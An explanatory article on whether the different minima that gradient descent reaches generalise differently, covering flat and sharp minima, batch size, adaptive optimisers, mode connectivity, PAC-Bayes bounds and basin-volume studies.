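# Do the different minima that gradient descent reaches generalise differently?

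## Training loss, test error and what it means to reach a different minimum

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples, such as correctly labelled photographs. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, in which case many combinations of weights fit the examples equally well, and training ends at one of them. Since the 1990s, researchers have disagreed about how much these combinations differ in their performance on new examples, and whether any difference is related to how flat or sharp the loss is around each one.

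The training loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. A setting of the weights that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution. Test error is the error rate on examples not used in training, and a network generalises well if its test error is low.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step goes the other way:

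new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so almost everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a random batch of examples, takes a step and then draws another batch. The number of examples in the batch is the batch size. The difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient of the whole training set is called gradient noise, and it is larger for small batches. Other optimisers, such as Adam, change the rule for turning gradients into steps.

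A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. The slope there is zero in every direction, so describing the loss nearby requires curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, holds the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most steeply curved direction, is a common measure of sharpness. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and flatness is the opposite. Networks that classify images usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so in experiments "minimum" often loosely means a setting with very low loss at which training stopped.

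### An example with two weights

A simple model multiplies two input numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the training loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)².

The gradient is the error (prediction minus right answer) times the input, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), wherever they are. If the weights start at (0, 0), the prediction is 0, the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). If the weights start at (4, −2), the prediction is again 0, so the steps are the same and the weights converge to (5, 0).

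| Start | End | Training loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, and they disagree about the new input by 4. Nothing in the training data favours either answer.

The Hessian of this loss has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The weights do not appear in it, so it is the same at both solutions. Its eigenvalues are 5, along the direction (1, 2), and 0, along the direction (2, −1). Solutions can therefore differ in what they predict without differing in sharpness. (The converse happens too: in a network with several layers, one and the same function can have many sharpness values.)

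The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (2, −1), and moving the weights from (1, 2) by twice this vector gives (5, 0). Both solutions lie on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, along which the loss is zero.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that in any linear model, however large, with at least as many weights as examples, the Hessian is identical at every interpolating solution. They also showed that SGD started at zero can reach only the interpolating solution with the smallest norm (the one closest to the origin), because each step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. In the example, that solution is (1, 2). So if a linear model trains to zero loss, the starting point determines where it ends up and the batch size has no effect. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, because the directions of its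 gradients change as the weights change. A small norm also does not reliably indicate good generalisation. On handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### Why a large network has so many solutions

The best-known demonstration that networks have more capacity than they need to fit correctly labelled data comes from the same 2016 paper. Zhang and colleagues used SGD to train a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for every training image. They trained it once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one. Both runs reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Test error was 14.25% with the true labels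 and 90.22% with the random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

Fitting the random labels required no change to the learning rate or any other setting, and training took only a small constant factor longer. With a mixture of true and random labels, the network still fitted all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

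The result is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why networks generalise, which is that a network may have a huge number of weights but can in effect represent only simple functions, and simple functions that fit the training data tend to fit new data as well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if this were so, random labels should have left a high training error, and they did not. Explicit regularisation, meaning anything added on purpose to favour some solutions, does not resolve the problem. Training with random crops of the images and with weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) reduced the test error on the true labels from 14.25% to 10.95%, which is a small gain compared with the gap between 14% and 90%.

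The two runs had different labels and therefore different training losses, so they do not by themselves establish that *one* training loss has both good and bad minima. A theorem in the paper fills that gap. It shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each, and those inputs can include the test images. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, at the 2,352 numbers per image that Zhang and colleagues used, a network with 122,352 weights has some setting that labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. The theorem does not show that training ever finds such a solution, but in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained one network to 100% training accuracy with a test error of either 15.2% or 44.0%, depending on where SGD started.

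Each training example imposes an equation and each weight is an unknown, so the interpolating solutions should form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. In the two-weight model that is 2 − 1 = 1, a line. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that this count usually holds for neural networks too. A network with several outputs has one equation per output per example, so for a network the size of the small Inception, with ten outputs and 50,000 examples, the surface would have 1,649,402 − 500,000 = 1,149,402 dimensions. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) explains that the proof requires a smooth activation function, a squared-error loss and possibly a tiny change to the data. The proof also allows for the surface to be empty. The networks in the random-label experiment do not meet the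 smoothness condition, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale.

### Paths of low loss between solutions

If you train a network twice from different random starting weights, the loss is usually very high midway along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. For a long time, this suggested that regions of high loss separated the minima, even on a surface with a million dimensions.

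Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, tried connecting two trained networks by a path with one bend. The path consists of two straight segments that meet at a third setting of the weights. To find this bend, they repeatedly picked a random position on the path, computed the loss there, and took a gradient step that moved only the bend. For ResNet-164, a 164-layer network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the trained networks had a test error of about 24.4%. The error peaked at 98.8% along the straight line between them and at 26.1% along the bent path. A second group independently found similar paths the same year, and the phenomenon became known as mode connectivity, where "mode" means a trained solution.

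The 2018 evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) noticed that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed on every run unless the user changes it. Two networks trained with the default seed therefore start from identical weights and end up close together. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to two independent networks, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15, which is about half the loss of an untrained network (about 2.3).

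Their own method is slower but works better. It moves some of the layers slightly towards the destination, rescales them (averaging unrelated weights shrinks their spread), trains briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats this thousands of times, bringing in more layers as it goes. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they found a path on which the training loss never exceeded 0.006. They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay. They conjecture that all the solutions SGD finds lie in one connected region, but say that no theory of this exists yet. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, had earlier joined a solution trained with batches of 100 to one trained with batches of 4,000. This is striking because people often describe these as a flat and a sharp minimum. However, they used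 the 2018 method, so the doubt about closely related endpoints may apply to their result too.

Connected solutions can make different predictions. Along the ResNet18 paths of Tian and colleagues, the test loss rises while the training loss stays low. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks along one of their paths and got a test error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% from averaging the two endpoints. The extra networks would not have reduced the error if they had computed the same functions as the endpoints with different weights.

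Much of the high loss along the straight line between two trained networks comes from how their neurons are ordered. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not what it computes. Two trained networks may therefore have similar neurons in different orders, in which case the midpoint between them averages unrelated neurons. If one network's neurons are first reordered to match the other's, the loss often stays low along the straight line. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used other symmetries as well as reordering to find low-loss straight lines between independently trained GPT-2 language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, reduced the loss barrier to almost nothing for language models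 with 160 million weights and to a small one for models with billions. Without such alignment, a low-loss path generally has to curve. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built curved paths for an image generator and for a model that matches images to captions, so these paths are not limited to classifiers.

Some minima are not joined by a low-loss path. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs a two-layer network in which no such path joins certain optima, but stresses that the experiments concern only the solutions gradient methods typically find. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW and Muon, two optimisers common in language-model training. In a narrow two-layer example, the two converge to zero-loss solutions with a provable barrier between them.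 But in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions that satisfy one optimiser's constraint on the weights form a connected set.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls "local optima" a misnomer for what training finds in networks of practical size. The phrase "a different minimum" is too well established to drop, but it usually means a different part of a large low-loss region, just as (5, 0) and (1, 2) are different points on the line.

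### Three views

Some researchers think the optimiser, including its batch size and learning rate, determines whether training reaches a better or worse minimum. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue for a broad version of this view in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. Others think most minima generalise well, so nearly any method that gets the training loss down will do. Still others object that the contrast between flat and sharp minima is an artefact of how one writes down the weights. Researchers disagree about whether models with equal training loss differ on new data, whether batch size and gradient noise decide which minimum training reaches, how far the learning rate restricts which minima it can reach, and whether flatness predicts or causes good generalisation.

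## The case that the optimiser selects among better and worse minima

The best-known argument that the optimiser matters is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones and that SGD with small batches tends to end at flat minima because its gradients are noisy. The first claim is about twenty years older than the second.

### Flat minima take fewer bits to describe

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based their argument on minimum description length, the principle that if two models fit the data equally well, the one that takes fewer bits to write down should predict better. They made the argument in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997).

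They start by choosing a tolerable level of training error. Around any setting of the weights that meets it, they draw the largest box in weight space in which the error stays tolerable everywhere. Δwᵢ is half the box's length along the axis for weight i, so all the weights can move at once, each by up to its own Δwᵢ, without the error getting too high.

Now suppose you want to send the network to someone else. You don't need to send the exact weights, because any point in the box will do. You only need to give weight i to a precision of Δwᵢ, and the number of bits this takes is, up to a constant,

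B = Σᵢ −log₂ Δwᵢ

At a flat minimum the box is large and B is small. In a network with a million weights, a minimum that tolerates changes of 0.01 in every weight takes about 3.3 million fewer bits than one that tolerates only 0.001.

A counting argument shows why fewer bits should help. Suppose a code for describing networks is fixed before anyone looks at the data. At most 2¹⁰⁰ networks have a 100-bit description. A network with a true error rate above 1% has a chance of less than 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting 10,000 random examples all right. Multiplying this by 2¹⁰⁰ shows that the chance of any such 100-bit network doing so is less than about 3 in 10¹⁴. So if a 100-bit network fits all 10,000 examples, its error rate is almost certainly below 1%. For a 1,000-bit network, the same reasoning guarantees only an error rate below about 7%. For a modern network with a million weights and 50,000 training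 examples, even one bit per weight is far too many for the argument to guarantee any limit on the error, though it still gives a reason to expect flatter minima to do better.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own derivation needs two assumptions. One is that minima of the training error lie close to the weights that unlimited data would favour. The other is that those ideal weights do not themselves need high precision. If the true pattern in the data does require finely tuned weights, a preference for flat minima will steer training away from it. (The length of a box's edge also depends on the scale in which one writes the weight, which is where later critics attacked.)

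They turned the argument into an algorithm that minimises the training error plus a multiple of B. In one test, networks learned a two-class problem from 200 points, with enough noise to make an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Over ten comparisons, the error rate averaged 1.22 percentage points above that limit with ordinary training and 0.08 points above it with the new algorithm, which switched off all but one of the hidden neurons. This is good evidence that deliberately favouring flat minima can help, but weaker evidence about ordinary optimisers, because the penalty B is explicit regularisation. The training losses also differed, because the ordinary networks went on to fit the outliers and the others did not.

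### The PAC-Bayes form of the argument

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") make a similar idea into a theorem. They apply to a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Before seeing the data, you fix a distribution P, the prior. After training, you pick a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights plus random noise. With n training examples, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples:

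L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n ]

For a network drawn at random from Q, L(Q) is the expected error rate on new examples and L̂(Q) is the expected error rate on the training examples. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior P. In words, the error on new examples is at most the training error plus a penalty that grows as Q moves away from the prior and shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

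Flatness matters because a wide Q is usually closer to the prior than a narrow one. Q can be wide at a flat minimum while the training error stays low, but at a sharp minimum a wide Q includes many weights with high training error, which raises the first term. If Q is P restricted to a low-loss region with probability V under P, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/V). This is the description length of the region in nats, and V is one measure of basin volume.

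Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation σ for every weight, with P centred on the starting weights and Q on the trained ones. If the centres are a distance d apart, then KL(Q‖P) = d²/(2σ²). With 50,000 examples and d = 10, a minimum that tolerates noise of σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 5,000 and a penalty of about 22 percentage points. A minimum that tolerates only σ = 0.01 gives a divergence of 500,000 and a penalty of over 200 points, which makes the bound useless.

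The theorem supports the case for flat minima less directly than people sometimes suggest. It only puts an upper limit on the error, so a sharp minimum with a high limit can still have a low error. The limit also applies to the network with noise added, not to the trained network itself. The penalty depends on d as well as σ, so a flat minimum far from the starting point can have a higher limit than a sharper one nearby.

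### Large batches and sharp minima

The standard evidence for the second claim, that small batches lead to flat minima, comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data, even though they reached similar training losses. This was a practical problem, because large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors.

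Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with the Adam optimiser, using small batches of 256 examples and large batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They trained each network five times with each batch size, from different random starting points, and stopped only when the loss no longer fell.

To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the solution for the highest training loss they could find. Each weight w could move by at most ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001 or 0.0005. If f is the loss at the solution and f_max the highest loss in the box, then

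sharpness = 100 × (f_max − f) / (1 + f)

The averages over the five runs are below, with sharpness measured at ε = 0.001. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and TIMIT is a collection of speech recordings.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
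| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Small batches gave better test accuracy on all six networks, and the large-batch solutions were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. On the deep CIFAR-100 network, the worst change inside the box raised the loss by about 0.13 at a small-batch solution and by about 4.2 at a large-batch one, almost enough to reach the loss from random guessing among 100 classes (4.6). But the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole.

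Test accuracy levelled off as training continued instead of peaking and then declining, so the difference doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, and stopping earlier would not have helped. Five of the six networks exceeded 99% training accuracy with both small and large batches. On the sixth, trained on TIMIT, large batches averaged 98.35% and small batches 99.99%, so part of that network's gap in test accuracy may come from a worse fit to the training data.

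Keskar and colleagues explain the results by gradient noise. Noisy steps can knock the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. Large batches produce too little noise to escape narrow valleys, so training settles in a valley near where it started. Two other findings fit this explanation. The small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch ones. Test accuracy also fell sharply once the batch size passed a threshold (about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and 15,000 for TIMIT), and sharpness changed at roughly the same point. However, the PAC-Bayes bound is looser for solutions farther from the starting weights, so the small-batch solutions' greater distance offsets some of the benefit of their flatness in that bound.

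A warm-start experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers trained a network for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with batches of 256 and saved the weights after each epoch. They then trained from each set of saved weights for another 100 epochs with large batches. Runs that started from the first few epochs ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while runs that started later ended at flatter minima and did better. So large batches can reach a good solution if small batches have first brought the weights to the right region. This is the best evidence in the paper that the route through weight space matters, because the final stage of training was identical in every run.

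Keskar and colleagues' experiments don't separate the effect of batch size from the effects of the number of training steps and the learning rate. On CIFAR, a batch of 5,000 means about a twentieth as many steps per epoch as a batch of 256, and training until the loss stops falling doesn't make the numbers of steps equal. They also don't report their learning rates, which matter because *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) found that test accuracy depends jointly on batch size and learning rate.

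The role of sharpness is more doubtful than that of batch size, partly because of results in the paper's appendix. When Keskar and colleagues added random flips, rotations and shifts to the training images, large batches reached 90.26% test accuracy on the deep CIFAR-10 network and small batches 89.82%, yet the large-batch solutions still had a sharpness of 469. A large-batch method that penalises each update for moving far from the previous weights raised test accuracy on the deep CIFAR-100 network from 57.81% to 62.51%. This closed most of the gap with small batches, but sharpness fell only from 422 to 355. They concluded that these methods do not fix the problem, because the minima are still sharp. But if the problem is poor test accuracy, the methods mostly did fix it on these networks, and sharpness had little to do with the improvement.

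### Adaptive optimisers and SGD

The rule for computing each step might affect which minimum training reaches, as batch size may. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad divide each weight's gradient by a measure of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as far per step as weights with large ones.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a linear problem in which the choice of optimiser makes a very large difference. The task is to predict a label that is either 1 or −1. The first input is the label itself, so a model that uses only this input is always right. The second and third inputs are always 1 and carry no information. Each training example also has its own extra inputs, one if its label is 1 and five if it is −1, which are 1 for that example and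 0 for all others. These extra inputs are useless for new examples, but a model can use them to memorise the training set.

Starting from zero, SGD again reaches the smallest-norm solution, which here relies almost entirely on the first input. The adaptive methods give every relevant weight the same size, because dividing by the size of the gradient removes the information about which inputs matter more. With weights of ±¼, a positive training example gets ¼(1 + 2 + 1) = 1 and a negative one gets ¼(−1 + 2 − 5) = −1, so the fit is perfect. For a new example, only the first three inputs count. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the formulas of Wilson and colleagues give these results:

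| Method | Weight on the first input | Weight on each constant input | Prediction for a new positive example | Prediction for a new negative example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.992 | −0.964 |
| AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adam | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

SGD classifies every new example correctly. The adaptive methods label everything positive, so they get all the negative examples wrong. Both solutions have zero training loss, so this proves that the choice of optimiser can determine whether training reaches a good or a bad solution. Flatness doesn't explain the difference, because the model is linear and so the Hessian is the same at both solutions.

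The example is deliberately extreme, and adaptivity itself may not cause the failure. Balles and Hennig point out in *Dissecting Adam* (2017) that the popular adaptive methods all take steps based mainly on the sign of each gradient. The proof does not apply to their own adaptive method, which begins with an ordinary gradient step.

Wilson and colleagues also compared the optimisers on real tasks. With a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60%. SGD also ended with the better fit to the training data, so this comparison does not isolate differences between minima that fit equally well. Their results on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) are more relevant, because on one parser Adam was among the best methods on the training data and the worst on held-out data.

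The main objection is that they did not tune the adaptive methods enough. They adjusted only the initial learning rate and how it decays, and left the other settings at their defaults. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code and found the same gap. When they also tuned the momentum (how much of the previous steps carries over into the next one) and a constant called ε, the gap almost disappeared.

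However, tuning can make Adam match SGD by turning it into SGD with momentum. Adam adds ε to the quantity it divides by, and if ε is very large, the division has almost the same effect on every weight. A match between tuned Adam and SGD therefore doesn't show that Adam with its default settings generalises as well as SGD. Choi and colleagues accept this, and suggest treating Adam with the default ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers. Their second result is harder to dismiss. In their own training setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule alone brought all the optimisers to the same test error, within the margin of error.

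To map the disagreement, Bell and colleagues trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 with 96 combinations of learning rate and ε, and compared SGD with Adam at each one. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two, and ε explained almost none. But their largest ε, 0.0001, was probably too small for Adam to behave like SGD. Comparing the two at the same learning rate is also a bit odd, because in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wilson and colleagues the best rate was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser may make little difference to test error if each optimiser has a suitable learning rate.

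Researchers also disagree about how much tuning is fair. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that tuning only Adam's learning rate is safer even with a fairly large budget, because tuning everything can give better results but is less reliable. SGD does not always perform better than Adam. When Choi and colleagues trained a transformer language model, Adam needed a quarter as many steps as plain SGD to get the same result. But this difference in speed is little evidence of which of several equally good fits an optimiser tends to reach.

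These experiments show that optimisers with particular settings can reach solutions with different test errors. They don't show that SGD can reach better minima than Adam can on image classification, because tuning removes most of the gap in test error.

### Shampoo and L-BFGS

Pascanu and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on test error. In a convex problem, such as fitting a linear model with a single best solution, every working optimiser reaches the same solution, so only their speed differs. They argue that researchers carried over the habit of comparing optimisers by speed to neural networks, where speed is not the only difference. A network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, but the optimiser further restricts which of them training can reach. On this view, researchers could design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, such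 as having few non-zero weights or retaining old skills when learning new ones.

Pascanu and colleagues' main example concerns networks forgetting earlier tasks as they learn new ones. Adam scales each weight's gradient separately. Shampoo, another optimiser, also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The researchers expected this to avoid unnecessary changes to the weights, and so to leave more of the network free for later tasks. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently, using the same starting weights for each optimiser. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had higher average test accuracy across the three tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW (a variant of Adam), and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

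In a second experiment, networks trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then on 2 and 3, and so on. At the end, the network trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still had some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

These results make it plausible that the choice of optimiser affects the resulting network, but they don't compare minima with equal training loss. A network that has forgotten the digits 0 and 1 has a high loss on them, so it no longer fits all the data it has seen. In the second experiment, the networks trained on each pair for only one epoch, so the two optimisers may not have fitted each pair equally well before moving on. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, and concede that reparameterising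 the weights without changing the optimiser might produce the same effects. For example, replacing each weight by a power of a new variable makes small weights change slowly, which leads to sparse solutions. An optimiser that takes smaller steps for small weights has much the same effect.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with L-BFGS, an older method that chooses the direction of each step using curvature estimated from past gradients. On MNIST, they trained four small networks with tens of thousands of weights each: a fully connected network, a convolutional one, a recurrent one and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. For each network and optimiser, they trained from 75 random starting points and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They then searched for low-loss paths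 between 300 random pairs of solutions from the same optimiser.

On every network except the autoencoder, the highest loss along the path between solutions was lower for SGD than for L-BFGS. The L-BFGS solutions also had larger weights and lay further apart. With long training, L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD, but on the same three networks its test loss reached its lowest point early and then rose steeply. Yu and Morozov conclude that SGD finds flatter, better-connected minima that generalise better.

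That conclusion goes further than their evidence. SGD used batches of 64 and L-BFGS used the whole training set, so the difference could come from gradient noise, L-BFGS's use of curvature, or both. They infer flatness from the paths rather than measuring curvature at the solutions. The steep rise in test loss accompanies a much lower training loss, so it does not show that solutions that fit the training data equally well generalise differently. It also does not necessarily mean more errors, because cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily and can rise while the error rate stays the same. The fairest comparison is between the solutions at each optimiser's lowest test loss. At those points, higher barriers still separated the L-BFGS solutions on three of the networks, but their test loss was about the same as SGD's.

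## The case that most minima generalise well whatever the optimiser

Tuning removes most of the gap in test error between SGD and Adam on image classification. That would make sense if nearly all the solutions they could reach were about equally good. The volume hypothesis would explain this. It holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, any method that lowers the training loss, and isn't designed to find bad solutions, will almost certainly end at a good one.

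"Room" needs a definition, because weight space is infinite. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) define it using a procedure called Guess and Check. You choose a probability distribution over weights, such as the one normally used for the starting weights, and draw sets of weights from it until one fits the training data. The room that a group of solutions takes up, or its volume, is the probability that Guess and Check ends in that group. So the volume hypothesis amounts to the claim that Guess and Check generalises well.

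The hypothesis allows bad minima to exist, and researchers have reached some on purpose, but it requires them to be too rare to reach by accident. Good minima don't have to be flat under this hypothesis, because a large volume can consist of one wide basin or of very many narrow ones.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2019) gives a reason to take this idea seriously. Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisation methods, two of which don't follow the gradient. With every method, the classifier generalised far better than a linear model with 298,369 weights, which fitted every training image but classified only 49% of the test images correctly. ResNet-18, with slightly fewer weights (269,722), classified 92% correctly. Both models were trained with SGD, so the optimiser can't explain the 43-point gap. Test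 accuracy varied across the 13 methods, but by much less.

### Measuring the volume of a basin

To get bad minima to compare with good ones, Huang and colleagues "poisoned" the training loss by adding a term that rewarded the network for getting a second set of examples wrong. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, ResNet-18 fitted all the training images with or without poisoning, but its test accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoning.

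They then estimated the basin volume around each minimum. From the minimum, they moved in a straight line in a random direction until the training loss exceeded 0.1, and recorded the distance r. They did this for 3,000 random directions. In a weight space of n dimensions, the volume is

V = ωₙ × average of rⁿ

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, this is π times the average squared radius, which is the area of a roughly round patch.

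The power n turns small differences in width into enormous differences in volume. If one basin is twice as wide as another in every direction, its volume is 2ⁿ times as large. With 270,000 weights, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. Huang and colleagues found that the good basins on SVHN were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger by volume than the bad ones, but in a network of that size this could correspond to a modest difference in width.

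The same arithmetic makes the estimate fragile, because in effect it depends only on the longest radius that the researchers happened to find. If one direction out of 3,000 reaches 1% further than the rest, it contributes about 10¹¹⁶⁷ times as much to the average as any other direction.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) discusses this problem and several others. Straight lines miss any part of the low-loss region that lies round a bend. The loss threshold is arbitrary. The true volume is often infinite, because multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by it can leave the predictions unchanged. Basing the volume on the distribution of starting weights, as Scherlis and Belrose proposed, avoids the infinity. Fan and colleagues think the estimate is still useful for ranking minima, because the differences between minima are usually much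 larger than the errors. In their experiments, 50 random directions gave the same trends as 500.

A deeper problem is that a poisoned network must get the second set wrong as well as fit the training set. That extra requirement, which an ordinary network doesn't have, might by itself make the basin small, whatever the network's test accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment without poisoning, in which they arranged points of two classes in rings that a circle could separate. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, SGD found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, a circle had to pass very close to many points, which made it a sharp solution, and SGD found irregular boundaries instead. The optimiser was the same in both cases, so this is evidence that SGD misses solutions that occupy little volume in parameter space, even sensible ones. However, a preference for wide margins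 would produce the same result even if volume played no part.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, counted functions instead of measuring basins. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images and stopping once it fitted them all. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They ran the training a million times from different random starting weights to see how often SGD reached each function.

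They also needed to know how often Guess and Check would reach each function. Drawing random weights until some fitted 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used an approximation called a Gaussian process. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images approximately follow a joint normal distribution, in which similar images have strongly correlated outputs. Standard formulas then give the distribution of outputs on the test images, conditional on the training labels. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from it.

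The two sets of frequencies agreed closely, usually to within a factor of ten for the most common functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results of both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, the chance of three or fewer errors on the 100 test images would be roughly 1 in 10²⁵. So nearly all the preference for good solutions was already present in untrained, randomly drawn networks.

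Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for Adam and other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

But second-order differences can matter a lot when choosing an optimiser. SGD made about 17% more errors than random sampling on MNIST, and in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wilson and colleagues, RMSProp made about 25% more errors than SGD. Someone asking why a network gets 2% of the answers wrong instead of 50% can mostly ignore differences of this size. Some of the disagreement about whether the optimiser matters seems to come from people asking these two questions.

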